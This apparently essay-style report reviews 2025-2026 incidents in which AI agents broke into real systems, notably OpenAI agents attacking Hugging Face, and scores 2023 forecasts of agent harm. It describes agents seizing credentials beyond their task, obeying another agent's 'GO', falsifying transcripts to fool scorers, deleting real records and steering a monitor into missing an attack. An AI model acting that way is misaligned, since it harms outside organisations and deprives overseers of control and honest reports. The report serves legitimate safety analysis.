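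### What the people at OpenAI did

Although nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, staff had made the attack more likely by asking the agents to hack, turning off many of the safeguards that customers get and setting tasks that might have no solution. In late May, one team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the managers who handled a related outage in July didn't know how significant this was. OpenAI later found that a monitoring system it already used elsewhere would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. In another test, adding ChatGPT's normal instructions and framework made the model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure.

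That last result offers some reassurance for ordinary users of OpenAI's products, but less about people who run models themselves and can leave out the safeguards. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon.

The attack also resembles two of the more theoretical fears from 2023. Hinton had worried that AI systems would create their own subgoals and seek control because control helps with almost any goal. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. They were still only trying to pass a test, but this led them to seek control over other people's computers.

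The agents also followed instructions from others without good reason. One paused because it had reasoned that the next step was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. Prompt injection exploits the same weakness, but no human attacker had planned this case. Some agents refused to take part, but over 90% of the 533 active on the message board at the height of the attack quickly joined in, even though, according to Wijk and colleagues, the agents realised that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

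Investigators could establish this because the agents reasoned in readable text, as Seth Herd had hoped in 2023. But that record wasn't fully reliable, because agents had worked on ways to falsify their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts Wijk and colleagues checked contained small falsified passages. In the cases they saw, the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer rather than people, but the same techniques could mislead a human reader.

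OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Wijk and Cotra, who work at METR, and Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, unpaid. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Their account is therefore good independent evidence of what the agents did that week, but OpenAI's explanation of how training contributed rests mostly on its own investigation.

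### Break-ins by Claude, Muse Spark and Gemini

Anthropic reported on 30 July that, after OpenAI's disclosure, it had reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations. Two of the three organisations hadn't noticed, according to *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026). A later search found a fourth incident, from January 2026. In all four, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left the model connected to the internet.

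Anthropic gave a fuller account in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*:

| Model | What it did outside the test | How it treated the signs that its target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package that 15 systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept describing its surroundings as a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded user data in bulk from a company and deleted records | Identified the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
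| An internal research model | Broke into outsiders' accounts | Concluded that it was in a copy of the internet, then stopped when it found out otherwise |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outsiders' systems after failing to abort its task | Not yet analysed in depth |

Opus 4.7 deleted the records of a real company that happened to share its name with the fictional target. In 2023, Bengio and Mowshowitz had described a much larger accident, in which an agent pursues its goal by means nobody intended. The deletion is a less clear example of this than it looks, because Anthropic had told the models to break into something. The models were wrong about whose systems they were allowed to attack.

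In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures because Claude had seemed to believe it was in a simulation. By September, it had changed its view. Its staff reran the Mythos 5 incident from various points with clearer evidence that the internet was real, and the model usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had shown recklessness and "biased reasoning", interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing. It admitted that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

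Anthropic still judged the problem narrow. It found no hidden goals, attempts to conceal evidence or cooperation between agents, and thought such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. But in a similar test that Anthropic built, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. One type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the surroundings were simulated. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate independently.

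The first three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those Anthropic reviewed. Many of the other runs may never have reached the internet, so this figure likely understates the risk among runs that did.

Meta and Google disclosed similar cases. In August, Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark model had exploited a weakness in another company's systems. Reuters' *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*, citing The Information, reported that the model had also made changes to those systems. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Meta blamed an error by Irregular, an outside testing firm. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta had promised a full account. In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May, also during one of Irregular's tests.

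Irregular had run the tests behind Anthropic's incidents too. The disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google are therefore strong evidence that models from several developers will attack real systems if someone connects them by mistake, but weaker evidence that such mistakes are common across the industry. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's case was different because its agents got onto the internet on their own.

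In another case, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also paused an unreleased model after it left its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. No damage to anyone outside OpenAI was reported, so the GitHub case is best treated as a near miss.

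US Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester told Meta in a letter that such setup errors were "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). She wanted federal testing standards and a duty to disclose failures. METR has asked companies to track incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases, ranging from harmless to serious, in which agents defied users' intentions, left test environments or faked results.

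### Fears that still have no counterpart

By early December 2026, nobody had documented an agent that copied itself to outside computers and kept running after its developer tried to stop it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came closest. They rebuilt their message board after OpenAI unknowingly wiped it, and later gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. But they were running on OpenAI's machines, and OpenAI's account describes no attempt to copy the model itself. They lasted as long as they did because people hadn't understood what they were doing, and most of the activity against Hugging Face faded when their runs ended.

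An escaped agent would also have to pay for computing power or steal it. During its test, Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number and failed to get any. It found a free way to finish what it was doing, but it was far from being able to support itself.

A worm, a program that spreads from one computer to the next, might not need to escape from anywhere. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, thought that personal agents would supply "exactly the ingredients that a worm needs" if they passed messages through email or shared documents, as OpenAI's agents had done through their message board. OpenClaw has already put agents with access to email on many private computers.

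As far as the public record shows, no one has used an agent to attempt the kind of mass killing that Bengio feared. The extortionist wanted money and the spies wanted information, so both had reasons to keep their victims functioning. ChaosGPT remains the best-known agent with an openly genocidal goal, and it ran on a model that could do almost nothing to achieve it. The events of 2026 don't show how a much stronger model would respond if a determined user gave it that goal, with or without its safeguards.

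The least settled remaining fear is that an agent might secretly pursue its own goals while appearing to cooperate. In September 2026, Syed and colleagues called this "largely theoretical at present capability levels". Anthropic found no sign of it in the break-ins, though its tests gave weak evidence that Mythos 5's stated confidence in the simulation didn't always match its internal state. But in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the Hugging Face investigators called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

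## How the 2023 predictions scored

Most of the warnings from spring 2023 came without a date or a probability, so later events can't prove them wrong. But users of the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold put probabilities on particular harms, and several writers published dated predictions. They generally expected serious harm from agents a year or more too early, but some of them described the agents of 2025 and 2026 quite accurately.

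### A date for the first significant harm

Metaculus collects probabilities from volunteers, combines them into a community forecast and scores the forecasters once the outcome is clear. On 14 May 2023, it opened *When will an agentized-LLM system like Auto-GPT be first reported…*, a question about the first report of someone using an agent based on a large language model (LLM) to do "significant real-world harm".

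The median date among the 43 forecasters was 5 May 2024, just under a year away. They gave a 25% chance of a date before 30 November 2023, a 75% chance of one before 13 January 2025, and a 4.3% chance of one after 30 December 2026. Metaculus stopped taking forecasts on 10 June 2023, so nobody could push the date back when agents did badly on benchmarks later that year. It lists the question as awaiting resolution, scheduled for 1 January 2027.

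The right answer depends on how much harm is "significant":

| Threshold | First documented case that seems to meet it | Position in the 2023 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Any loss outside a test | AutoGPT's abandoned databases at Pinecone, probably 2023 | Probably before the median |
| A business loses live data, even temporarily | Replit's coding agent, July 2025 | In the last quarter |
| A criminal uses an agent against many organisations | Extortion with Claude Code, reported in August 2025 | In the last quarter |
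| Agents break into a company on their own initiative | The attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | In the last quarter |
| A death, or $10 million of damage | No clear case by early December 2026 | Probably in the final 4.3% |

The word "used" in the question suggests a deliberate act. On that reading, the extortion campaign is the best candidate, because Replit's customer wasn't trying to hurt anyone and nobody at OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face. The median was then about 15 months too early. That is a fairly ordinary miss, since even for well-calibrated forecasters, a quarter of outcomes should fall in the last quarter of their range.

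A strict reader could object that Claude Code is a commercial programming tool, while AutoGPT was a free, general-purpose agent. OpenClaw is more like AutoGPT, but the best-documented harm from an individual's OpenClaw agent is an unwanted dating profile, which few people would call significant.

Rules about human involvement can exclude even more. On Manifold, people trade shares in predictions with play money, and the price serves as an estimated probability. A later market there was about whether an agent would seriously damage a major company. Under its rules, a bug from Claude Code wouldn't count if a human reviewer had approved the code. One commenter thought this excluded most of the near misses they had in mind.

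### The odds of a major cyberattack

Four months after the question about harm, Metaculus opened *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs in some…* (2023), with a deadline of 1 January 2025. It would resolve Yes if credible sources reported an attack that killed someone, caused at least $10 million in damage, or left a medical facility, a government facility or a company worth $100 million unable to continue its basic functions. Manifold's market on the same question, *Will a major cyberattack/malware use LLMs in some important way…*, copied these rules. Metaculus resolved its question No, and the last community forecast was 0.4%.

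Earlier forecasts were far higher, as the community's score shows. Metaculus's "baseline score" for a yes-or-no question is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), averaged over the time the question is open, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0, and someone who is certain and correct scores 100.

The community scored 16.2, according to Metaculus, which gives p = 2^(−0.838), or about 0.56. It therefore did about as well as someone who gave a 44% chance of an attack throughout. Since the community's forecast ended near zero, it must have been above 44% at some point. For a version of the question with a deadline of 30 September 2024, Metaculus showed a combined forecast of 35% from 32 forecasters, with the middle half between 25% and 63%.

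The rules were easier to satisfy than "major cyberattack" suggests, so these numbers are less alarmist than they look next to the quiet record of 2023 and 2024. Criminals were already shutting down hospitals with ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. Shutting down a single hospital would have counted if a language model had helped in an "important" way and reporters had found out. One Manifold trader asked whether mass phishing emails written by a model would count, which isn't mentioned in the rules.

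Forecasters gave much lower odds when the rules demanded more damage or a more exotic method:

- On Metaculus' *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country…* (2023), about a disaster caused by an AI cyberattack before 2025, the community scored 95.1. That is equivalent to a constant forecast of about 3%. The question resolved No.
- Two Metaculus users, dschwarz and will_aldred, asked in *Will a theft of >$10M of intellectual property…* whether people would widely attribute such a theft to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The median forecast was 5% and the mean was 10.1%. Manifold's copy of the question resolved No.
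- For an attack using models that copied themselves, 41 forecasters gave 0.5% in Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses autonomously self-replicating LLMs…*

Counting each of these as a separate success would be a mistake because the questions overlap heavily. One large AI cyberattack in 2024 could have changed several answers at once, and the same forecasters may have answered more than one question.

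Longer-range forecasts of an AI disaster before 2032 also depend on how much harm counts as a disaster. In Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction…*, 135 forecasters gave a 75% chance of a malfunction causing at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. On a similar question with a threshold of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion, the Metaculus forecast was 40%.

### Scoring a forecast with the Brier score

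The Brier score is simpler than Metaculus's measure and very common. For a yes-or-no question, it is (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability, from 0 to 1, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score for several questions is the average of their individual scores, and lower scores are better.

The cyberattack forecasts work out as follows:

| Forecast | Brier score for the actual result, No | Brier score if the result had been Yes |
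|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.00002 | 0.99 |
| 35% | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| 44% | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The 0.4% forecast gets an almost perfect score, but it came shortly before the deadline. A 35% forecast made much earlier might have taken more skill. A fair comparison has to use forecasts from the same day or average each person's score over the whole period.

Luck also has a large effect on the score for a single question. Suppose someone correctly judges that an event has a 35% chance. Their Brier score will be 0.12 if the event doesn't happen and 0.42 if it does. Their expected score is 0.35 × 0.65, or about 0.23, and no other forecast would do better on average. For comparison, *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a score of about 0.095 for a crowd of human forecasters on 177 Metaculus questions. Far fewer questions about the 2023 agents have resolved, so a precise average for them would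 be misleading.

### Self-improvement by July 2023

On 3 May 2023, the Metaculus user NMorrison opened the question *Before July 1, 2023, will an agentized-LLM system improve itself?* It attracted 226 forecasters, five times as many as the question about harm. The final forecast was 1%, and the question resolved No.

The community's baseline score on Metaculus was 81.3, equivalent to a constant forecast of about 12%, which again suggests that forecasts were higher earlier on. A 12% forecast is high for a two-month window, though it would have been more reasonable under a generous definition of self-improvement. Such a definition could include an agent that rewrites its own prompts and gets slightly better results, even if the model stays the same.

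Forecasters also took self-improvement seriously as a policy problem. That May, Metaculus's professional forecasters met outside experts at a two-day workshop, summarised in *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023). Of the policies they considered, they were most optimistic about export controls on AI models and API restrictions, particularly those meant to block requests that could lead to repeated self-improvement.

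Metaculus linked the two questions in *Agentized LLM Improves self by July 1, 2023?* (2023) to find out whether self-improvement would make the first harm happen sooner. The recorded medians for the first harm include 11 May 2024 and, on another copy of the linked question, 9 March 2024, both within two months of the main forecast. The linked question adds little information because forecasters considered self-improvement unlikely, so their forecast without it had to be close to the main one.

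### Whether agents would "mostly work" by the end of 2024

Forecasters were more sceptical about the agents' usefulness. In the Manifold market *Will AutoGPT-style AI Agents mostly work before the end of 2024?*, the creator wrote that AutoGPT and BabyAGI went off course on complex tasks and got stuck in loops. The creator planned to settle the market by trying newer agents and considering whether people commonly used them. An early copy of the page shows a probability of 20% with 55 traders, and a later one shows 17% with 60.

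The creator gave summarising the state of an industry as an example task. The agent would search the web, read pages, search again based on what it had found, and produce something better than a single search could. Research tools that did roughly this appeared in the second half of 2024, according to Understanding AI, so 17% was too low by that standard.

Traders disagreed about whether those systems counted. The creator thought o1 and a similar Google model had "unlocked" the missing ability, since they could reason at length without getting stuck. Another trader replied that o1 thinks for a while and gives one answer, whereas an agent like AutoGPT has to keep working by itself. The trader said that o1 still lost track of its task in a loop like AutoGPT's, and that their team had also tried Devin, a coding agent, and hadn't found it useful.

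The creator leaned towards settling the market at 50% or 75%, which Manifold allows. The Brier score can still be calculated, with the settlement value as o. A forecast of 17% scores 0.03 if the answer is No, 0.11 at 50%, 0.34 at 75% and 0.69 if the answer is Yes. The score could therefore depend heavily on how the creator interprets a word like "mostly".

Manifold's *Will AI automate GUIs by end of 2024?* (2024) had a much more precise test. GUIs are the windows, buttons and menus through which people use computers. The market would resolve Yes only if its creator, blindfolded and using only voice commands, could get an agent to resolve that same market within 30 minutes. It resolved No. Anyone could check this result, though it depended on how well one agent handled one website.

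Traders were much more confident about narrower work. Manifold's *Will AI agents be able to regularly code small features for us…* traded at 80% at one point. It required an agent to take a description of about a paragraph and write code that the user would accept after only a few comments. Traders set the two prices at different times and for different deadlines, but that alone can hardly explain a gap of about 60 points. Traders apparently expected agents to become useful for programming well before they could handle whatever a user asked.

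### An internet full of bots, and a 65% chance of damage

In April 2023, Seth Herd predicted in *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* that within a year there would be "an internet full of LLM-bots" thinking and acting. This clearly hadn't happened by April 2024. The closest thing to it came in early 2026, nearly two years later, when OpenClaw became popular and agents got their own social network.

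Herd later reviewed the prediction and gave some reasons for the delay. He had expected models to reason well step by step once they were run in a loop, but they needed special training because people seldom write down all their reasoning. Agents were also surprisingly bad at reading web pages. He had assumed language models could easily read HTML, the code behind a page, but real pages are so untidy that developers spent a lot of time working around failures. Models that could look at an image of the page did better. He also thought developers had been more enthusiastic about building better models than better agents.

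*Some of my predictable updates on AI*, a blog post from October 2023, gives a 65% chance that misuse of AI would cause concrete damage, such as a cyberattack costing more than $100,000, by the end of 2024. It also gives a 10% chance of a "medium warning shot", meaning an AI-enabled attack that costs hundreds of millions of dollars or kills hundreds of people.

The 65% forecast is hard to score because it can be read in several ways. Criminals were already using cloned voices to steal money in April 2023, so on a loose reading it had come true before the author made it. The example of a cyberattack suggests a narrower reading. In a reply to a comment, the author said they had been surprised not to see a statistically significant increase in cybercrime, deepfakes or misinformation yet. That would be a third test, and a single theft couldn't show whether it had been met.

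The 10% forecast did better. No language model agent is known to have caused damage on that scale by the end of 2024, and if nothing else caused such damage either, the forecast's Brier score is 0.01. The author would also have been "slightly surprised" to see agents renting their own computing power by then, and one commenter said they would have been very surprised. Both expected this not to happen, so the lack of a documented case from 2024 doesn't show which of them made the better forecast.

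### Zvi Mowshowitz's list

In April 2023, Mowshowitz published the most detailed set of predictions about AutoGPT and its successors. He apologised for giving few dates and wrote that he would probably change his mind about many of the predictions by the end of May. His best guess was that agents would start to have economically important effects once they could use something like GPT-4.5, or in about a year if such a model took a long time to arrive.

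| Prediction | By the end of 2023 | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No string of major incidents or achievements in the short term | Right | The quiet period had ended |
| The best agents do bounded tasks with known methods | Mostly right | Right for several years, but general agents such as OpenClaw had become popular |
| Prompt injection is a major problem | Right about the weakness, with no documented attack on an AutoGPT user | Right, though few losses are well documented |
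| People waste larger and larger sums of money | Only small losses on record | Partly right: larger losses, but no clear pattern of growth |
| Someone widely distributes a system that they really shouldn't | No clear case | Arguably right, because of OpenClaw |
| Economically important effects begin in about a year | Not yet due | Right, or a few months early |
| By the end of 2023, agents run loose and nobody can shut them down | Wrong | Still no documented case |
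| Agents on GPT-5-class models are more robust and scarier | No such model yet | Right |
| Economic pressure gives agents more authority | Little sign of it | Right |

Some of these predictions were safe. Nearly everyone who had briefly used AutoGPT could have predicted that it would stay limited for a while, and better models were always likely to produce better agents. The prediction about bounded tasks was more informative. Mowshowitz expected successful agents to be "less universal, less auto", to choose from methods already known to work, and to ask people for help. The AutoGPT Platform, which Richards built in 2024, is close to this description. Coding agents also fit it, since they work on one kind of task and can run tests on the result.

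He overstated one point about prompt injection. He wrote that anyone who carelessly gave an agent free internet access or let it read their email would have "a high probability of regretting it". Many OpenClaw users have done roughly this, and there is little evidence that a large share of them regret it. Some could have had data stolen without noticing, but then they would have no reason to regret it.

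The prediction about money is difficult to refute because Mowshowitz expected losses of "ascending orders of magnitude" but added that the public wouldn't always hear about them. The documented bills include $60 from a looping program and $2,400 from a database that Claude Code chose. The second is 40 times the first, or more than one order of magnitude larger, but two bills are too few to tell a trend from chance.

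Mowshowitz also thought it most likely that safety testers would find something in a GPT-5-level model that everyone would previously have considered a reason not to release it, and that the company would add safeguards, change its criteria and release it anyway. We can't score this prediction without a list from 2023 of the findings that should have blocked a release, and he didn't give one. Without that list, critics and the company could disagree about whether almost any release was a broken promise or a reasonable response to better safeguards.

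### Agents beyond anyone's control

The prediction that people would "set loose" an agent by the end of 2023 was the clearest miss in the table, and one of the few on Mowshowitz's list with a deadline. ARC Evals' tests that year suggested that GPT-4 agents were far from being able to survive on their own. Manifold's *Will AI spread through malware before 2025?*, which covered another year, resolved No. A Yes required an AI program to break into a computer and install a copy of itself there, and that copy had to do the same to another computer. The AI also had to write code and choose how to attack, since an ordinary virus that carried a model wouldn't count.

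By June 2026, researchers in Toronto had built a laboratory worm that met much of that description. According to CleverHans, their research group's website, a freely downloadable language model directed the worm as it spread between Linux computers, Windows computers and internet-connected devices, finding and exploiting different weaknesses. A traditional worm often relies on one vulnerability, so fixing it can stop the worm, but this one could look for another.

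The researchers kept their worm in an isolated virtual network, so it doesn't fulfill Mowshowitz's prediction. But unlike the GPT-4 agents of 2023, it doesn't depend on a key that OpenAI could cancel. Gary McGraw, who heads a non-profit for AI security, told Fortune (*A new AI powered computer worm could prove to be the stuff…*, 2026) that even smaller downloadable models were now good enough to control a worm.

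According to Mowshowitz, Sarah Constantin didn't expect an agent to threaten humanity's existence in the 2020s, and probably not in the 2030s. Nothing so far contradicts that prediction, though the agents of 2026 are much better at adapting to obstacles than she might have expected.

### Where the forecasts went wrong

Timing errors are the easiest to measure. On the most natural reading, the median forecast put significant harm about 15 months too early. The bots Herd predicted arrived nearly two years late, and agents beyond anyone's control have still not appeared, almost three years after their forecast date. Mowshowitz's guess of about a year for economic effects, which depended on a better model, was much closer, since useful agents began to appear in the second half of 2024. Herd had expected a lot from the loop itself, but it turned out to need models trained differently.

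Forecasters also misjudged how harm would happen. The Metaculus question was about someone using an agent to do harm, and Mowshowitz expected people to be "deeply stupid" with their agents. Criminals and spies did use agents deliberately, and some users were careless. But several of the most serious cases began when AI companies and their contractors tested how well models could hack. None of the predictions here anticipated that professional safety and security tests would be a leading source of break-ins.

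The low probabilities for billion-dollar disasters held up well, while the forecast on the cyberattack question was high because its threshold was modest. The harms of 2025 and 2026 were serious for the organisations involved, but most victims could recover. Lemkin got his database back, and Hugging Face rebuilt its machines. Forecasters who predicted "significant harm" without defining it and those who predicted that agents wouldn't cause a catastrophe could both claim success on the basis of these cases.

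Small samples make it hard to say how confident forecasters were. Metaculus' *Will a large-scale cyberattack in which Generative AI plays an important causal…* (2025) shows a 19% chance for 2025, from only three people. Seven traders on a Manifold market gave a 16% chance that hacking done mostly by language models would cost its targets more than $10 million by 2025. One newcomer with a strong opinion could have moved either number a lot. The first harm had 43 forecasters, but they had chosen to answer a question about dangerous agents, so they may have been more worried than most people.

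Most of the wrong predictions about harm overestimated how much there would be and how soon. Forecasts of AI's abilities have often erred the other way. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) describes earlier forecasts for two benchmarks, one of competition mathematics and the other of exam questions. The models' scores were at the far upper end of what forecasters had considered possible.

Forecasters have also predicted that one kind of harm would come later than it did. A Metaculus forecast made after the 2023 question closed gave a median date of 6 June 2029 for an AI gaining unauthorised access to systems outside its designated environment. Claude had apparently done this by January 2026, more than three years earlier, although its testers had connected it to the internet by mistake. OpenAI's agents did it in July 2026 after getting onto the internet by themselves.

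## What the episode teaches about forecasting harm from new agents

Most forecasts in 2023 treated harm from agents as a single event that would or wouldn't happen by some date. Forecasters can see more clearly what they are assuming if they split the expected harm into parts:

expected harm = N × s × c × u × L

Here N is the number of runs (users multiplied by runs per user), s is the share of runs that head toward harm, c is the chance that the agent completes the harmful course, u is the chance that nobody stops it, and L is the average loss if it succeeds. In spring 2023, frightened commentators talked mostly about s and L. They thought somebody would obviously ask an agent to do something terrible, and that the harm could be enormous. The reviewers who found AutoGPT useless were talking about c.

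### A hundred harmful runs

Suppose people start 100,000 runs and 0.1% of them, or 100, are meant to cause harm. Each harmful task takes 50 steps, and one unrepaired mistake ruins it, so c, the chance of completing the task, is the per-step reliability raised to the power of 50. Suppose also that people stop half of the runs that would otherwise succeed, and that each run that does succeed costs its victim $10,000.

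| Per-step reliability | Chance of completing 50 steps | Completions before anyone intervenes | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 0.5 | $2,600 |
| 0.99 | 61% | 60 | $300,000 |
| 0.999 | 95% | 95 | $480,000 |

For a fifty-step task, raising per-step reliability from 0.90 to 0.99 multiplies the harm by about 117, while raising it again to 0.999 adds only about 60%. For any long task, most of the increase in harm occurs within a fairly narrow range of reliability, so a small error in estimating the model's reliability can make the harm forecast wrong by a factor of a hundred. Short tasks are less sensitive to reliability. An agent with a per-step reliability of 0.90 already completes a five-step task 59% of the time, compared with 95% at 0.99.

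These inputs are invented, and nobody knew the real value of s in 2023. If each of the five estimates is typically off by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent, their product is typically off by a factor of 3^√5, or about 12. The formula is therefore better for finding which factor matters most than for estimating harm in dollars.

### How little a quiet release rules out

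At a per-step reliability of 0.90, there is about a 60% chance that none of the 100 harmful runs succeeds, so the most likely outcome is no harm, even though 100 people tried to cause it.

That clean record is consistent with anything from zero to about 350 successful attacks using the next model, even if every success would have been noticed. If no harm occurred, the expected number of completions was probably below three. At 0.90, three completions correspond to about 580 harmful runs. If the next model reaches 0.99 and nothing else changes, those runs would produce about 350 completions.

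By the same reasoning, the next model would complete a five-step harm at most about five times. AutoGPT's quiet year was decent evidence that few people were using agents for short, simple harms, but almost no evidence about long ones such as an extortion campaign.

The other factors also change when agents improve. People run a working agent more often, watch it less closely and connect it to more valuable accounts, as OpenClaw's users did. If there were ten times as many runs, twice the chance that nobody intervenes and five times the loss, the harm would be multiplied by another 100. But developers can train models to refuse, defenders get better tools, and people who would set a destructive goal as a joke may stop once the agent can carry it out.

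### Where the formula breaks down

A single destructive step is enough to cause an accident, whereas a harmful plan fails unless nearly every step succeeds. If q is the chance that a step is destructive, the chance of at least one accident in n steps is 1 − (1 − q)^n. With q at one in 10,000, the 100,000 runs in the example would produce about 500 accidents, nearly all of them in runs whose users meant no harm. Better agents make fewer mistakes per step, but people give them longer tasks. An agent with half the rate of destructive steps and tasks ten times as long would have about five times as many accidents per run.

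Al Hasan and Biswas collected cases of this kind of harm. Of their 547 confirmed failures of coding agents, 411 degraded a system, 170 lost data and 101 breached security. A forecaster who counted only malicious users would have predicted none of them. A single probability of being stopped is also inadequate for some accidents, because the harm depends on when they are stopped. The developer with the $2,400 database bill eventually stopped the charges, but the size of the loss depended on how long the developer took to notice them.

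Forecasting attacks by third parties requires different inputs. In a prompt injection, the user's goal is harmless, so the forecaster has to estimate how many agents read text from strangers, how often attackers plant instructions in that text, and how often the agents follow them. Attackers choose their targets, so the attack rate rises when agents become popular and have access to something worth stealing. An attack on the agent's own software, like the compromised release of Amazon Q Developer's extension, could reach all of its users at once. If such an attack has a 1% chance of happening each year and would hit 100,000 people, the expected number of victims is 1,000 a year. But in 99 years out of 100 there would be no victims, so several years without an attack are only weak evidence that the risk is low.

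Retries help attackers, because a fraudster needs only one success. At a 0.90 success rate per step, 200 attempts at the 50-step task give a 64% chance of at least one success if failures are random. METR's data on GPT-5 suggest that many failures aren't random, so repeating the task would probably help less than this.

A person who checks the work helps much more. Suppose a criminal splits the 50 steps into five equal parts and has the agent repeat each part until it is right. Each ten-step part succeeds 35% of the time, so the whole job takes about 140 steps on average, counting each failed attempt as ten steps. An agent working alone would need about 9,700. This is one reason to expect supervised crime well before fully automated crime. The spies who used Claude Code in 2025 worked roughly this way.

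The formula also treats runs as separate and assumes that harmful goals come from users. Neither was true of the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents coordinated among themselves, so a survey of users' intentions would not have produced a useful value of s.

### GPT-2 and the fake news that came later

In February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but released only a much smaller version. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed four misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake social media posts, and automated spam and phishing. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. It then released larger versions in stages. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), this gave it time to analyse risks and benefits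 between releases.

When the full GPT-2 model came out that November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Outside researchers had trained versions of it to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, but only as a demonstration. OpenAI's finding mostly covered the smaller versions, since it was only then releasing the largest one to the public. OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat, and it expected misuse to become more likely as models became more reliable and coherent.

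OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3, but that the misuse "often comes in different forms than we feared most". OpenAI had prepared mainly for risks such as political propaganda and malware, but it also had to deal with spam for dubious medical products and people role-playing racist fantasies. Because it was worried about long misleading articles, it limited the length of the model's output, then found that this had little effect on violations of its rules. It came to think that short posts boosting misleading content might be the greater risk.

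Fake articles also appeared. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who were trying to place almost 100 fabricated news stories under the names of seven invented reporters. The operatives had written the stories with ChatGPT, and legitimate outlets had published some of them, according to a researcher quoted in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026).

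GPT-2 closely resembles AutoGPT. In both cases the early tool was weak and the first months were quiet, and better models later caused some of the predicted harms along with others that few people had expected. But to do harm, GPT-2 only had to write one convincing text, which a person could then publish, whereas AutoGPT had to complete a long series of actions. OpenAI could also hold GPT-2 back for nine months, while nobody could have held back AutoGPT, a short Python program that many people could have written.

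### Deepfakes that worked but changed little

The predictions about deepfakes in the 2024 elections were more dramatic. According to Tech Policy Press, Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, compared AI deepfakes of politicians to "an atomic bomb" that could change voters' preferences. Brookings reported that six weeks before the American election, more than half of Americans were extremely or very concerned that people would use AI to spread misleading information. It considered the alarm premature and based on very little evidence.

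In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in Wired's list of election deepfakes and found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78. In one of these, a candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his voice to talk to voters. They estimated that each of the 39 deceptive cases would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to produce without AI. They also cited a count of misinformation about the American election in which fakes made without AI were seven times as common as AI-generated ones.

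Kapoor and Narayanan were checking their own forecast that AI wouldn't cause a flood of misinformation, and they acknowledged that the list might be missing many cases. But other researchers reached similar conclusions. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) found that the predicted outsized effects had not happened and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025), using a different database, found that deceptive deepfakes were only a fraction of the political deepfakes online.

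The best-known deceptive case was a robocall that used a fake version of President Biden's voice to tell New Hampshire voters not to vote. It reached up to 20,000 people. The man who made the audio said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1. PolitiFact reported that the consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, and that the call stood out partly because nobody repeated it.

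In the formula, c was already close to 1, because the voice clone worked. The harm stayed small because it was hard to reach voters and change their minds, and because of the threat of prosecution. A more realistic clone would do little about any of these. AutoGPT was limited mainly by its model, which companies were working hard to improve. The lack of much harm from deepfakes in 2024 is therefore better evidence about later elections than the lack of much harm from agents in 2023 was about later agents.

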